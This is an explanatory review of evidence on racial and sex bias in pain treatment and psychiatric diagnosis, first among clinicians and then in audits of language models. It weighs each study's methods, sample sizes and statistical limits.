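Many experiments on language models vary a patient's race and sex together, so the human evidence on race matters here too. It is more consistent than the evidence on sex. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which 57% of Black emergency patients with broken limbs received pain medication, compared with 74% of White patients, although both groups reported similar pain. In another study it cites, doctors underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients.

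A gap in prescribing doesn't show which group received the wrong treatment, since doctors may have given White patients too many opioids. A study of patients with advanced cancer avoided this problem by comparing prescriptions with World Health Organization guidelines. It found that 35% of patients from racial minorities received the recommended medication, compared with 50% of other patients.

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether false beliefs about biology contributed to the gap. They gave 222 White medical students and residents two short cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other White, and the researchers varied which patient had which condition. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a medication. The researchers counted an opioid as correct because at least eight of ten experienced physicians had chosen one for each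 case.

The participants then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of which were false. About half rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. For example, 40% of first-year students and 25% of residents thought that Black people might have thicker skin. On average, however, participants accepted about 12% of the false statements.

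Participants with more false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's. They were also about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend the correct treatment for the Black patient. Participants with fewer false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and their treatment recommendations did not differ significantly between the two patients.

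On average, these participants did not think Black patients felt less pain, although people often cite the study as evidence that doctors do. The two groups' opposite tendencies roughly canceled out, leaving no overall effect of race. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, also found no overall racial difference in pain ratings when they compared these trainees with two language models. The study can't show that false beliefs caused the bias, because Hoffman and colleagues measured the beliefs and did not change them. It also can't show whether a patient's sex affects pain ratings, because each participant saw only patients of his or her own sex.

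The treatment result is also somewhat fragile. In two alternative statistical analyses, it narrowly missed significance.

In *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment and treatment*, a follow-up analysis, Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) looked at 111 non-White trainees from the same project. These trainees held false beliefs at about the same rate as the White trainees, but their beliefs did not predict bias in pain ratings or treatment. The smaller sample made an effect harder to detect, but the difference between the two groups in how strongly beliefs predicted bias was statistically significant. The non-White trainees may have ignored the beliefs when they judged patients or corrected for them.

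FORRT's *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat the 2016 research. Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) made that attempt in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, which covered only experiments run on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Hoffman and colleagues had recruited 92 White members of the public there for an experiment separate from the one with medical trainees. The failed attempt was therefore almost certainly a repeat of the Mechanical Turk experiment. FORRT lists no replication of the experiment with medical trainees.

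*Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found that Black and White Americans, registered nurses and nursing students all assumed that Black people feel less pain. The researchers traced this assumption to perceived social status. Participants seemed to think that people who had lived through more hardship would feel less pain, so the assumption may not depend on beliefs about biology.

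### Diagnoses that follow a patient's sex

Clinicians give some psychiatric diagnoses mainly to women and others mainly to men. As with race, we can't tell from clinic rates alone how much of this is bias, so vignette experiments are better evidence.

The best-known experiments concern three personality disorders. Clinicians diagnose histrionic personality disorder (dramatic emotion and a need for attention) and borderline personality disorder (unstable moods, relationships and self-image) mostly in women, and antisocial personality disorder (a pattern of deceit and disregard for other people's rights) mostly in men.

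Ford and Widiger (1989) recruited 354 psychologists for *Sex Bias in the Diagnosis of Histrionic and Antisocial Personality Disorders*. Some diagnosed patients from full case histories that described them as male, female or of unspecified sex. These psychologists were more likely to diagnose histrionic personality disorder in women and antisocial personality disorder in men, even when the case histories were otherwise identical. Others judged whether individual features of the cases met specific diagnostic criteria, and they showed no sex bias. This suggests that the bias enters when clinicians move from symptoms to an overall diagnosis. If so, having them check each criterion separately might reduce it.

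Becker and Lamb (1994), in *Sex Bias in the Diagnosis of Borderline Personality Disorder and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, gave clinicians a case with features of both disorders. The clinicians considered the borderline diagnosis more applicable when the patient was a woman. The choice of diagnosis matters to patients because borderline personality disorder describes a flaw in someone's personality, whereas PTSD describes an injury.

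A large American household survey published in 2008 found borderline personality disorder in 6.2% of women and 5.6% of men, a difference that was not significant. If that is right, women outnumber men among clinic patients with the diagnosis largely because of who seeks treatment and how clinicians diagnose them. Braamhorst and colleagues' *Sex Bias in Classifying Borderline and Narcissistic Personality Disorder* (2015), an experiment with 180 psychologists in training, suggests that the bias depends on how clear the case is. The patient's sex affected the trainees' diagnoses when a case had some features of both disorders but did not fully meet the criteria for either. It had no significant effect on the clear cases.

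Clinicians could miss many girls with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) even if they treated the same symptoms alike in both sexes. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) cites estimates of 1.6 to 2 males diagnosed for every female. Girls are more likely to have mainly inattentive symptoms, such as losing things and drifting off in class, and are often diagnosed later. A girl who daydreams quietly doesn't disrupt a lesson the way a boy who keeps leaving his seat does, so adults have less reason to send her to a clinic.

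Experiments suggest that bias contributes as well. In *Effects of Child Gender and Symptom Type on Referrals for ADHD by Elementary School Teachers* (Sciutto, Nolfi and Bluhm, 2004), 199 teachers read descriptions of children and were more willing to refer boys, whichever type of symptom the child had. The evidence from clinicians suggests excess diagnoses in boys more than missed cases in girls. For *Is ADHD Diagnosed in Accord With Diagnostic Criteria?*, Bruchmüller, Margraf and Schneider (2012) sent case descriptions to German child therapists. When a child did not meet the criteria, about 17% of the therapists diagnosed ADHD anyway, more often in boys.

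**Depression in men.** McCalla, Li and colleagues write in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026) that clinicians are more likely to diagnose depression in women than in men with identical symptoms or similar scores on standardized measures. They add that depressed men may be irritable or aggressive, or may drink heavily, while diagnostic criteria and screening questionnaires emphasize sadness and hopelessness. A clinician who applied those criteria identically to everyone would still miss some depressed men. An experiment that gives a man and a woman the same textbook symptoms could not detect this defect in the criteria.

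The vignette evidence is clearer for the public than for clinicians. In *Mental Health Literacy of Depression*, Swami (2012) had about 1,200 British adults read about a depressed person named either Jack or Kate. They were more likely to say that Jack had no mental health disorder than to say the same of Kate. This might help explain why friends and relatives overlook depression in men, but it doesn't show that psychiatrists do.

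**Eating disorders.** McCalla and colleagues describe a stereotype of the anorexia patient as a "skinny, White, affluent girl", which may lead clinicians to miss the illness in other people. An experiment directly supports this for Black women. In *The Impact of Client Race on Clinician Detection of Eating Disorders* (2006), Gordon and colleagues gave 91 clinicians an account of a young woman's disturbed eating and varied only her race. When she was White, 44% of the clinicians recognized a problem, compared with 41% when she was Hispanic and 17% when she was Black. About 30 clinicians read each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

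The case that clinicians miss eating disorders in men rests more on diagnosis rates and the history of the criteria. Until 2013, the DSM's criteria for anorexia included the loss of menstrual periods, which reflected a view of the illness based on women. But men may also be less likely to seek help for a condition they regard as a women's disease, which would lower their diagnosis rate even if clinicians were unbiased. Contrary to the human stereotype, the language models that McCalla and colleagues tested diagnosed anorexia more often in male patients than in female patients with the same symptoms.

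## Do language models diagnose or treat Black psychiatric patients differently?

No published study has shown that language models diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black patients than in White patients with identical symptoms. Researchers have found that models sometimes recommend different treatment for Black patients or describe them in different words, though these differences are often hard to tell from random variation. American clinicians seem to diagnose schizophrenia in Black men who actually have mood disorders, but none of the studies focused on this error.

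### Treatment plans

In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025) gave ten hypothetical psychiatric cases to three commercial models (Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini) and to NewMes-15, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3 that runs locally. There were two cases each of schizophrenia, depression, anxiety, ADHD and eating disorders.

TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs* describes three versions of each case. The neutral version did not mention race. The implicit version gave the patient a name that population research links with Black people. The explicit version used the same name and identified the patient as Black. Four models produced a total of 120 answers, each containing a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

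A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist compared the answers and scored them for bias from 0 to 3, with 3 as the most biased. Diagnoses changed little from one version to another. *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* (Lutton, 2025) reports that most of the scores for diagnosis were 1.5 or lower. Treatment plans changed more, and most of the models scored 2.0 or higher for their treatment of schizophrenia and anxiety, according to TechTarget. NewMes-15 had the highest scores overall and Gemini the lowest.

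Some of the changes would matter a great deal to a patient. ChatGPT and NewMes-15 recommended medication for an ADHD case when the prompt did not mention race, but not when it said the patient was Black. In depression cases, Claude suggested guardianship, in which a court lets someone else make decisions for the patient, only when the prompt said the patient was Black. Gemini put more emphasis on drinking less alcohol in anxiety cases, again only when the prompt said the patient was Black.

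Drinking less is reasonable advice for many anxious people, so Gemini's change did not necessarily make the plan worse. The change would still be a sign of bias if Gemini did not give the same advice to a White patient who drank as much. Recommending guardianship is harder to defend, because it takes away a person's legal rights and depression seldom calls for it.

The high scores in the schizophrenia cases were for the models' proposed treatments, though the headline of Lutton's article could make readers think the models overdiagnosed schizophrenia in Black patients. Poor treatment recommendations would be a separate bias from overdiagnosis, and possibly a more harmful one.

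### Problems with the scores

The audit compared a Black patient with a patient of unstated race, so some of the changes might have come from adding any name or racial label to the prompt. A version that described the patient as White would have tested this, but the audit had none. In *Generative AI*, an annotated review for consultation-liaison psychiatrists, Gershengoren (2025) also points out that the neutral cases may have contained hints about race. If a model had already guessed that a "neutral" patient was Black, the comparison would understate its bias.

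This objection applies less to Claude's guardianship suggestion. The implicit and explicit versions used the same name, so the name alone can't explain why only one of them led Claude to suggest it. The added words about race might explain the difference, but it could also be due to chance.

Chance is a serious problem because, as Gershengoren notes, the researchers collected only one answer for each version. Suppose a model recommends medication for a particular ADHD case 80% of the time, whatever the patient's race. There is a 16% chance (0.80 × 0.20) that its answer to the neutral version will include medication and its answer to the explicit version won't. The audit had 40 combinations of model and case. If each involved one optional recommendation like this, chance alone would make about six recommendations appear only in the neutral version and about six others only in the explicit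 version. Real treatment plans contain several recommendations, so chance could produce more differences.

ChatGPT and NewMes-15 both dropped medication, which is less likely to happen by chance. But the researchers did not predict that change in advance, and among so many plans, a few such coincidences would not be surprising.

The scoring doesn't solve the problem, because both raters could have scored ordinary variation between answers as bias. Gershengoren describes them as blinded, but they compared answers across the three versions, and any answer that repeated the patient's name or mentioned race would have revealed its version. The very close agreement Gershengoren reports between the raters means only that they applied the scale in the same way. A useful check would have been to include two answers to the same neutral prompt, without telling the raters, and see how they scored that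 pair.

The sample was also very small, with each model's score for schizophrenia treatment based on just two cases. The examples are worrying enough to justify a larger test, but they don't establish how often any of these models would recommend worse treatment for a Black patient.

### Diagnoses in 97 training cases

*Implicit Gender, Racial, and Ethnic Biases in Large Language Models* (Pendse, Jain and colleagues, 2025) audited six models, some general and some specifically medical, between October 2023 and June 2025. The researchers took 97 cases that the American Psychiatric Association uses to teach the DSM and changed the names, pronouns and descriptions to suggest 39 demographic groups, but kept the symptoms the same. They then compared the models' diagnoses with the official answers.

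The most accurate model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the researchers analyzed it in more depth. It gave at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases. In 70.3% it also gave at least one diagnosis that was not in the official answer. Its accuracy was higher for female patients and lower for non-binary patients, but did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity.

That result is only partly reassuring, because a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still overdiagnose schizophrenia in one of them. For example, if 100 Black patients and 100 White patients all have bipolar disorder, a model might correctly list bipolar disorder for 83 patients in each group but also list schizophrenia for 20 of the Black patients and 10 of the White patients. It would be 83% accurate for both groups if accuracy means listing at least one correct diagnosis, but it would have falsely diagnosed schizophrenia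 in twice as many Black patients as White patients.

The additional diagnoses are therefore a better place to look for bias than the accuracy rate, and Pendse and colleagues found racial patterns in GPT-4o's diagnoses. The model diagnosed antisocial behavior and "cultural bereavement" (grief over the loss of one's homeland or culture) only in patients of color. It also used words like "disruptive" more often for Black men.

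These findings could reflect stereotypes, for instance that people of color are immigrants or are likely to break the law. The abstract does not include a count of the answers with labels given only to patients of color, so it is unclear how much weight those labels deserve. One pass through the audit would involve 3,783 prompts (97 cases in 39 versions each), so the labels could be extremely rare.

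A label that appears only a few times may miss White patients entirely by chance. Suppose one in five prompts described a White patient, and the model assigned a rare label without regard to race. If the label appeared three times, there would be a 51% chance that none of the three patients was White (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The chance would fall to 11% if the label appeared ten times, and to about 1% if it appeared twenty times. The one-in-five share is hypothetical, but any audit that includes several groups of color and only one White group will have the same problem. Because a model can choose from hundreds of diagnoses, a few rare ones will probably appear in only some groups by chance.

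The label may also have come from very few cases. Cultural bereavement makes little sense unless the case mentions migration or a similar loss. If only one of the 97 did, the finding would be evidence of how GPT-4o handled that case, but not much evidence of how it responds in general.

The finding about "disruptive" is more relevant here than one about all patients of color because it concerns Black men specifically. A clinician who reads that a patient is disruptive may expect trouble from him before they meet. But the word also appears in the names of some disorders, such as disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, so the model could have used it in diagnoses as well as in descriptions of patients' behavior.

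Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan's audit also found that the models sometimes diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, a category the DSM no longer includes. There is no indication that the models gave this diagnosis to Black patients more often than to others, though American psychiatrists did in Loring and Powell's 1988 experiment. Models that still use the category have probably learned from some older psychiatric writing, and they could have picked up a bias from that period too.

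Pendse and colleagues conclude that language models "reproduce and reinforce clinical biases even when symptoms are constant." The racial results don't support a claim that strong. The detailed findings come from one model, and they concern cultural bereavement and antisocial behavior, while the evidence of bias in human clinicians is strongest for a different diagnosis.

### Referrals for a mental health assessment

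Other researchers have asked whether a patient's identity affects whether a model recommends a mental health assessment, a step that comes before diagnosis. Such a recommendation can help a patient whose illness would otherwise go unnoticed, but it can also lead a doctor to treat chest pain as anxiety.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 invented emergency department cases. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the cases, so the researchers did not test it. Two doctors checked 200 of the cases and revised fewer than 5%. Each case had a control version with no demographic details and 23 versions that added a label for race, income, housing, sexual orientation or gender identity. The models answered four multiple-choice questions about each version, on urgency, further tests, treatment and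 whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

The answers about mental health varied most. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend an assessment when the patient was homeless than when the case gave no demographic details. The increase was 40.6% for transgender men. Alibaba's Qwen-2-72B recommended assessments 36.4% more often for bisexual patients. Some effects were decreases, such as Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model recommending fewer assessments for Arab patients.

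The abstract lists Black patients among the groups that were more likely to get recommendations for "urgent care, invasive procedures, or mental health assessments", but the increase in urgency was small. With all nine models combined, the models called Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients "urgent" in only 1.5 to 1.8 more cases in every hundred. A difference that small can be statistically significant because the researchers collected 432,000 answers.

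They also calculated an overall bias score from the absolute difference between each group's average and the control average. Absolute differences are never negative, so random variation raises the score instead of canceling out. The score also doesn't show whether a model refers too many Black patients or too few. The separate comparisons for each question show the direction of the difference, and they are the better evidence.

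The researchers then published an expanded study in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, with 1,000 cases, 32 demographic versions and 1.7 million answers. Its best-known result concerns LGBTQIA+ patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that models recommended mental health assessments for these patients six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* instead reports that models recommended them six to seven times more often than for other groups of patients. Neither comparison estimates the effect of being Black.

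A later test of ten models on gastroenterology cases had similar results. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports odds ratios for a recommended mental health assessment, compared with control cases:

| Description of the patient | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black and homeless | 1.63 | 1.33 to 1.99 |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 | 1.23 to 1.84 |
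| Low income | 1.49 | 1.21 to 1.82 |
| Unemployed | 1.48 | 1.21 to 1.81 |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 | 1.18 to 1.77 |

Three of these descriptions combine race with something else, so their odds ratios can't isolate the effect of race. The increase for homeless patients appeared in every racial group. In this test, describing a patient as poor or unemployed, without mentioning race, changed the models' recommendations about as much as describing the patient as a Black transgender woman.

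*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an emergency triage audit with a similar finding. The audit, which judged models against what actually happened to patients, found that information about psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use led the models to make harmful changes in priority, while information about race, language or insurance did not.

A model like this could still contribute to a racial disparity. If a hospital's Black patients are more likely to be homeless, a model that reacts only to homelessness will refer them for assessment more often, and an audit that changes only the patient's race would miss this. The referrals may not be biased, since homeless people have higher rates of mental illness and a doctor might reasonably take that into account. But it is hard to see why a homeless patient with a broken wrist should need a mental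 health assessment if other patients with the same injury don't.

Multiple-choice questions about a finished case also differ from ordinary clinical work. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers plan to simulate multistep clinical conversations. Such simulations could matter especially for psychiatric diagnosis, since a finished case can't show whether a model would fail to ask Black patients about their mood, as some clinicians seem to.

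### Tests of schizophrenia diagnosis

Several studies have tested how well models diagnose schizophrenia, but they mainly compare models with clinicians. In *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health*, Gemini, Claude and two versions of ChatGPT correctly diagnosed every case of depression, social phobia and PTSD, but ChatGPT-4 did worse than the other models and the human professionals on early and chronic schizophrenia. *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Raballo, Ravenda and Mira, 2025) discusses how models compare with leading international psychiatrists.

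ChatGPT-4's errors suggest that a schizophrenia diagnosis can be somewhat uncertain for models, as it was for the doctors in Boberg and colleagues' study, so a patient's identity could affect it.

More recent research does report models' accuracy by race. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) tested Llama 3, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini on psychiatric screening for white and non-white people. GPT-5 mini's accuracy ranged from 56% to 84% across these comparisons. But the statistical tests compared the models with one another within each racial group, so they don't show whether a given model treats white and non-white people differently. The "non-white" category also combines Black people with groups toward whom clinicians may have quite different biases.

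Equal accuracy could also hide false diagnoses of schizophrenia in Black patients, as in the bipolar example above. To detect them, researchers would have to report how often the model diagnosed schizophrenia in each group, separately for patients who have the illness and patients who don't.

The choice of cases matters just as much, because a model can't overdiagnose schizophrenia in a patient who has it. Bouguettaya and colleagues' two schizophrenia cases could only reveal whether a model missed the illness in a Black patient. Cases of ADHD or an eating disorder are not much more useful, because few models would mistake them for schizophrenia whatever the patient's race. Black men with psychotic symptoms during mania or depression are most at risk of clinicians misdiagnosing them with schizophrenia, but none of the audit's five diagnoses was bipolar disorder. Pendse and colleagues' 97 cases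 cover far more of psychiatry. A count of schizophrenia diagnoses by race among the psychotic mood disorders in that set would be a better test of this error than the overall accuracy rate.

The lack of a positive finding so far is only weak evidence that models are free of this bias. But we also can't assume that models share it just because clinicians have it. In ambiguous eating disorder cases, for example, McCalla and colleagues found that models leaned toward diagnosing depression when the patient was Black, which is the kind of diagnosis clinicians are thought to miss in Black patients.

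Most of the models in these studies are also old by the field's standards. Omar and colleagues ran their first tests in September 2024, on GPT-4o and open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3.5 families. Pendse and colleagues finished their tests in June 2025, the same month Bouguettaya and colleagues published their audit. Even GPT-5 mini, the newest model named here, is older than the leading models in use in December 2026. Developers may since have reduced the reported biases or introduced others.

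## Do language models take women's pain less seriously?

Recent language models seem to rate women's pain about the same as men's when the symptoms are identical. The most careful test so far, from November 2026, found no consistent sex difference in pain ratings across 17 models, although its results on opioids were less precise. Researchers have barely tested whether models attribute women's physical symptoms to anxiety or stress, as doctors sometimes do.

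### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) contains 55 written cases for testing whether a model's treatment of pain depends on the patient's race and sex. A clinician wrote them to cover acute and chronic pain, with and without cancer, and pain after surgery. In 50 of the cases the patient should receive an opioid, so a model that refuses one undertreats the patient.

The researchers gave these 50 cases to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to the answer "No". For GPT-3, this probability averaged 25.6% and was highest for Black women (26.6%) and lowest for White men (24.8%).

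GPT-3 was 7% more likely, in relative terms, to refuse a Black woman an opioid than a White man, but the difference is only 1.8 percentage points. It never put the probability of "No" above 50%, so if it had always given its most likely answer, it would have offered every patient an opioid. If it had picked answers at random according to their probabilities, it would have refused about two more patients per hundred among Black women than among White men.

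The gap between women (26.1%) and men (25.2%) was even smaller. It was 1.4 points among Hispanic patients and half a point among White patients. The pattern was different for GPT-2, with Asian men most often at a disadvantage.

GPT-3's bias against Black women was in the same direction as clinicians' bias. The results suggest that a model can pick up this disparity from text, but they are weak evidence about today's chatbots because neither model had been trained on human ratings.

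*Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) tested eight other models, including GPT-4, on the Q-Pain cases and found no significant overall effect of the patient's identity. Some pairs of identities did differ. Meditron, a medical model, was less likely to give Hispanic women pain medication for three of the five kinds of pain, while GPT-4 was more likely to give it to them after surgery. But eight models, five kinds of pain and 28 possible pairs of identities make 1,120 comparisons. If identity had no effect, about 56 would still reach the usual 5% threshold by chance, so a few differences in opposite directions are not much evidence of bias.

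In *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*, Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024) took 40 real cases of headache or abdominal, back, muscle or joint pain from a database of hospital notes. They rewrote each case for every combination of six racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, then gave all 480 versions to both GPT-4 and Gemini. They found no effect of race or sex on the models' pain ratings, or on which opioid the models recommended, at what dose and how early in the treatment plan.

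Gemini had about twice GPT-4's odds of recommending a strong opioid, but it was probably less likely to rate pain as "severe". The abstract says it was more likely to, which is probably a wording mistake, since the odds ratio given there (0.57) indicates the opposite. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* also reports that GPT-4's most common rating was "severe" and Gemini's was "moderate".

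The abstract's conclusion that race and sex "did not influence" the recommendations is too strong. The researchers did not measure the models' noise floors, so we can't tell how large a bias the test could have missed.

### The November 2026 audit

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, by Richard Young and Alice Matthews, covers far more models. (The first author of the GPT-4 and Gemini study is a different Young.) Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and many open-weight models, which hospitals can run on their own computers.

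Each prompt told the model it was a physician and asked it to rate the patient's pain from 0 to 10, choose a treatment and give a one-sentence reason. The patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, with the White man as the baseline. Some prompts stated the patient's race and gender ("a 38-year-old Black woman"), and others implied them with a name.

The researchers began with four small open-weight models and six cases of their own, including a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine. In a pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the models repeated that number every time, and the other two repeated it in 83% and 61% of their answers. Copied ratings don't show how a model judges pain, so the researchers replaced the number with a description of behavior, such as pacing and grimacing.

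With the revised cases, no identity differed significantly from the White man in pain ratings or strong opioids once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. When given only names, Google's Gemma 3 appeared to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, mostly because of one of the two White male names. It rated Greg Baker's pain at 7.67 on average and the other fifteen names between 7.73 and 7.83. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the test, the researchers might have reported a bias against White men.

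The second study tested all 24 configurations on the same six cases and 17 of them on the 50 Q-Pain cases as well. This produced 58,080 answers and 1,386 comparisons with the White man. Of these comparisons, 25 were statistically significant before correction, and none were after correction across the whole study.

In every comparison, Young and Matthews could rule out an average difference in pain ratings of more than one point, and in 237 of the 238 Q-Pain comparisons they could rule out more than a quarter of a point. For patients with chronic pain, a change of about two points is clinically important. The differences between women and men of the same race had no consistent direction.

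Young and Matthews also applied a less strict correction, separately within each configuration, and six differences remained significant. All six favored Black patients over White men and appeared only when the prompt stated the patient's race. For example, Beam, an open-weight model released in October 2026, rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than White men's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning on, offered Black women an opioid ten percentage points more often. Logé and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-3. Young and Matthews suggest that later training may have taught models to respond carefully to a stated race, though they did not test this.

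### How much bias the audit could have missed

The results for opioids are less reassuring. The first study could not rule out differences of around 20 percentage points. On the Q-Pain cases, the researchers made 238 comparisons of how often a model offered an opioid. They could rule out a difference of more than ten points in 229 of them, but a difference of more than five points in only 170. Many of the comparisons could therefore have missed a bias about half the size of the 11-point gap that Chen and colleagues found between men and women.

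The cases may also have been too clear-cut to reveal a difference. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time. When a model offers almost everyone an opioid, few decisions are close enough for the patient's identity to change them. Some cases also included an obvious physical cause, such as a fracture on an X-ray. Testing whether models show the disbelief that women with chronic pain describe would require cases with normal scans and blood tests.

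Recommendations varied much more between models than between patients. Depending on the configuration, 6% to 93% of answers to the Q-Pain cases gave the White man the high opioid dose. A compressed copy of Gemma 3 on the researchers' own computer recommended the high dose 25 percentage points less often than a fuller copy on a commercial service, though their surrounding software also differed. A hospital's choice of model and settings could therefore affect a woman's treatment more than her sex does.

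The audit has several other limitations:

- Young and Matthews used one wording of the prompt for each set of cases and required short answers in a fixed format. A model might reveal a bias in a long conversation that it doesn't reveal in a score.
- Most of the models were small or no longer current. None of the leading models of December 2026 was among them.
- The researchers did not register their analysis in advance. They wrote their hypotheses in final form after seeing the first study's results, and none of the hypotheses concerned sex.
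- They drafted their six cases with Claude, and no clinician reviewed them.

Other kinds of tests have had different results. Young and Matthews cite a palliative care study that used prompts designed to provoke bias. Experts judged a third of GPT-4o's answers biased. They also cite their own earlier audit of emergency triage, in which switching the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of five models' answers. These percentages don't measure whether women or men fared worse, but they are a reason not to assume that a result about pain scores applies to other decisions.

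*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) did find a bias against women in pain treatment. The study had three Chinese models rate their agreement with statements about patients from 1 to 5. Agreement with giving pain treatment was slightly higher when the patient was a man, averaging 4.25 for men and 4.12 for women on one statement, and 3.24 and 3.07 on another.

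The difference was in the same direction as the bias in emergency departments, but it was less than a fifth of a point. The models gave over a thousand answers for each sex on each statement, but each statement apparently concerned only one case. The average is therefore precise for that patient but doesn't show how the models would treat other women.

### Why a larger study found differences

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) concluded in *LLM-Guided Pain Management* that models' recommendations for acute pain depend on a patient's social background. They gave ten models 1,000 cases, half of them involving cancer. Each case appeared once with no social details and 33 times with labels for race, income, housing, sexual orientation or gender identity. The models answered ten questions about every version, for a total of 3.4 million answers.

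The models gave nearly identical pain scores to every group. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because the cases included the patient's own pain rating, which the models may have copied.

Opioid recommendations did vary. In cases without cancer, the models recommended an opioid for 38% of patients with no label, about 36% of low-income patients and 41% of homeless patients. In cancer cases, they recommended one for 80% of patients with no label and 85% of patients described as Black and homeless. Most of the significant differences were the opposite of undertreatment, with the models recommending opioids more often for disadvantaged patients. The exceptions were low-income and middle-income patients without cancer.

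The paper also reports these differences as odds ratios, which make them look larger. For Black homeless patients without cancer, the odds ratio was 1.73, but the overall percentages (41% against 38%) give about 1.1. The reported figure is probably higher because it comes from a statistical method that accounts for differences between cases. Most cases get the same answer whatever the label, so a small overall change can reflect a much larger one in borderline cases.

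These findings are compatible with those of Young and Matthews, partly because their sample sizes differ. Omar and colleagues had 5,000 answers per label about opioids in cases without cancer. On the Q-Pain cases, Young and Matthews had 150 answers for each combination of identity, configuration and way of conveying the identity. With 150 answers, it is easy to miss a three-point difference that would be easy to detect with 5,000. Such a difference would also fall well inside the ten-point margin Young and Matthews used.

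The labels mattered too, since the largest effects were for homelessness, which Young and Matthews did not test. "Homeless" suggests more about a patient's circumstances than a name or a sex does. A doctor might wonder whether the patient can store medicine safely or return for a follow-up visit, and a model can learn the same associations from text. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5's decisions in 500 emergency cases varied with social labels at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o.

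Finally, the studies differed in what they measured. Both found little or no difference in pain scores, but the biggest differences in the larger study came from questions that Young and Matthews did not ask, such as how likely the patient was to misuse drugs. On a risk score that combined addiction, drug-seeking and failure to follow treatment, homeless patients without cancer averaged 4.27, compared with 2.84 for patients with no label.

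The 3.4 million answers are less useful for studying women's pain than their number suggests, because the main results include no comparison of women with men, apart from a few labels such as "Black transgender woman" that combine gender with other characteristics.

### Psychological explanations for physical symptoms

A model could rate a woman's pain at 8 out of 10, as it would a man's, and still tell her that the cause is stress. Pain scores can't detect this kind of dismissal. The study of 1,000 pain cases comes closer to detecting it, because it also included a question about whether psychological stress was affecting the patient's pain.

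In cases without cancer, the models answered yes for 49% of patients with no label, 39% of White patients and 84% of Black homeless patients. The table gives odds ratios for these answers and for the opioid recommendations, relative to patients with no label.

| Label (cases without cancer) | Stress affects the pain | Opioid recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Black and homeless | 8.35 | 1.73 |
| Homeless | 7.45 | 1.64 |
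| White and homeless | 5.51 | 1.61 |
| Black transgender woman | 3.51 | 1.28 |
| Black and gay or lesbian | 2.69 | 1.31 |
| Low income | 2.51 | 0.78 |

For most of these groups, the models were more likely to recommend an opioid as well as to give a psychological explanation, so they were not treating the pain as imaginary. Homelessness is stressful, and stress can make pain worse, so a psychological explanation may sometimes be correct. The results for low-income patients are more concerning, because the models rated them as more stressed and recommended fewer opioids.

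The odds ratio for the stress question was higher for Black transgender women (3.51) than for Black transgender men (2.36). This could mean that models attribute women's pain to stress more readily, or it could reflect stereotypes specific to transgender women. It can't replace a comparison of otherwise identical men and women.

Digestive symptoms would be a good test, because doctors often find no visible disease behind them. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* also asked the models whether each patient had a functional bowel disorder, meaning one without visible disease. But only about 9% of the patients were female, so the study is a poor test of how models treat women.

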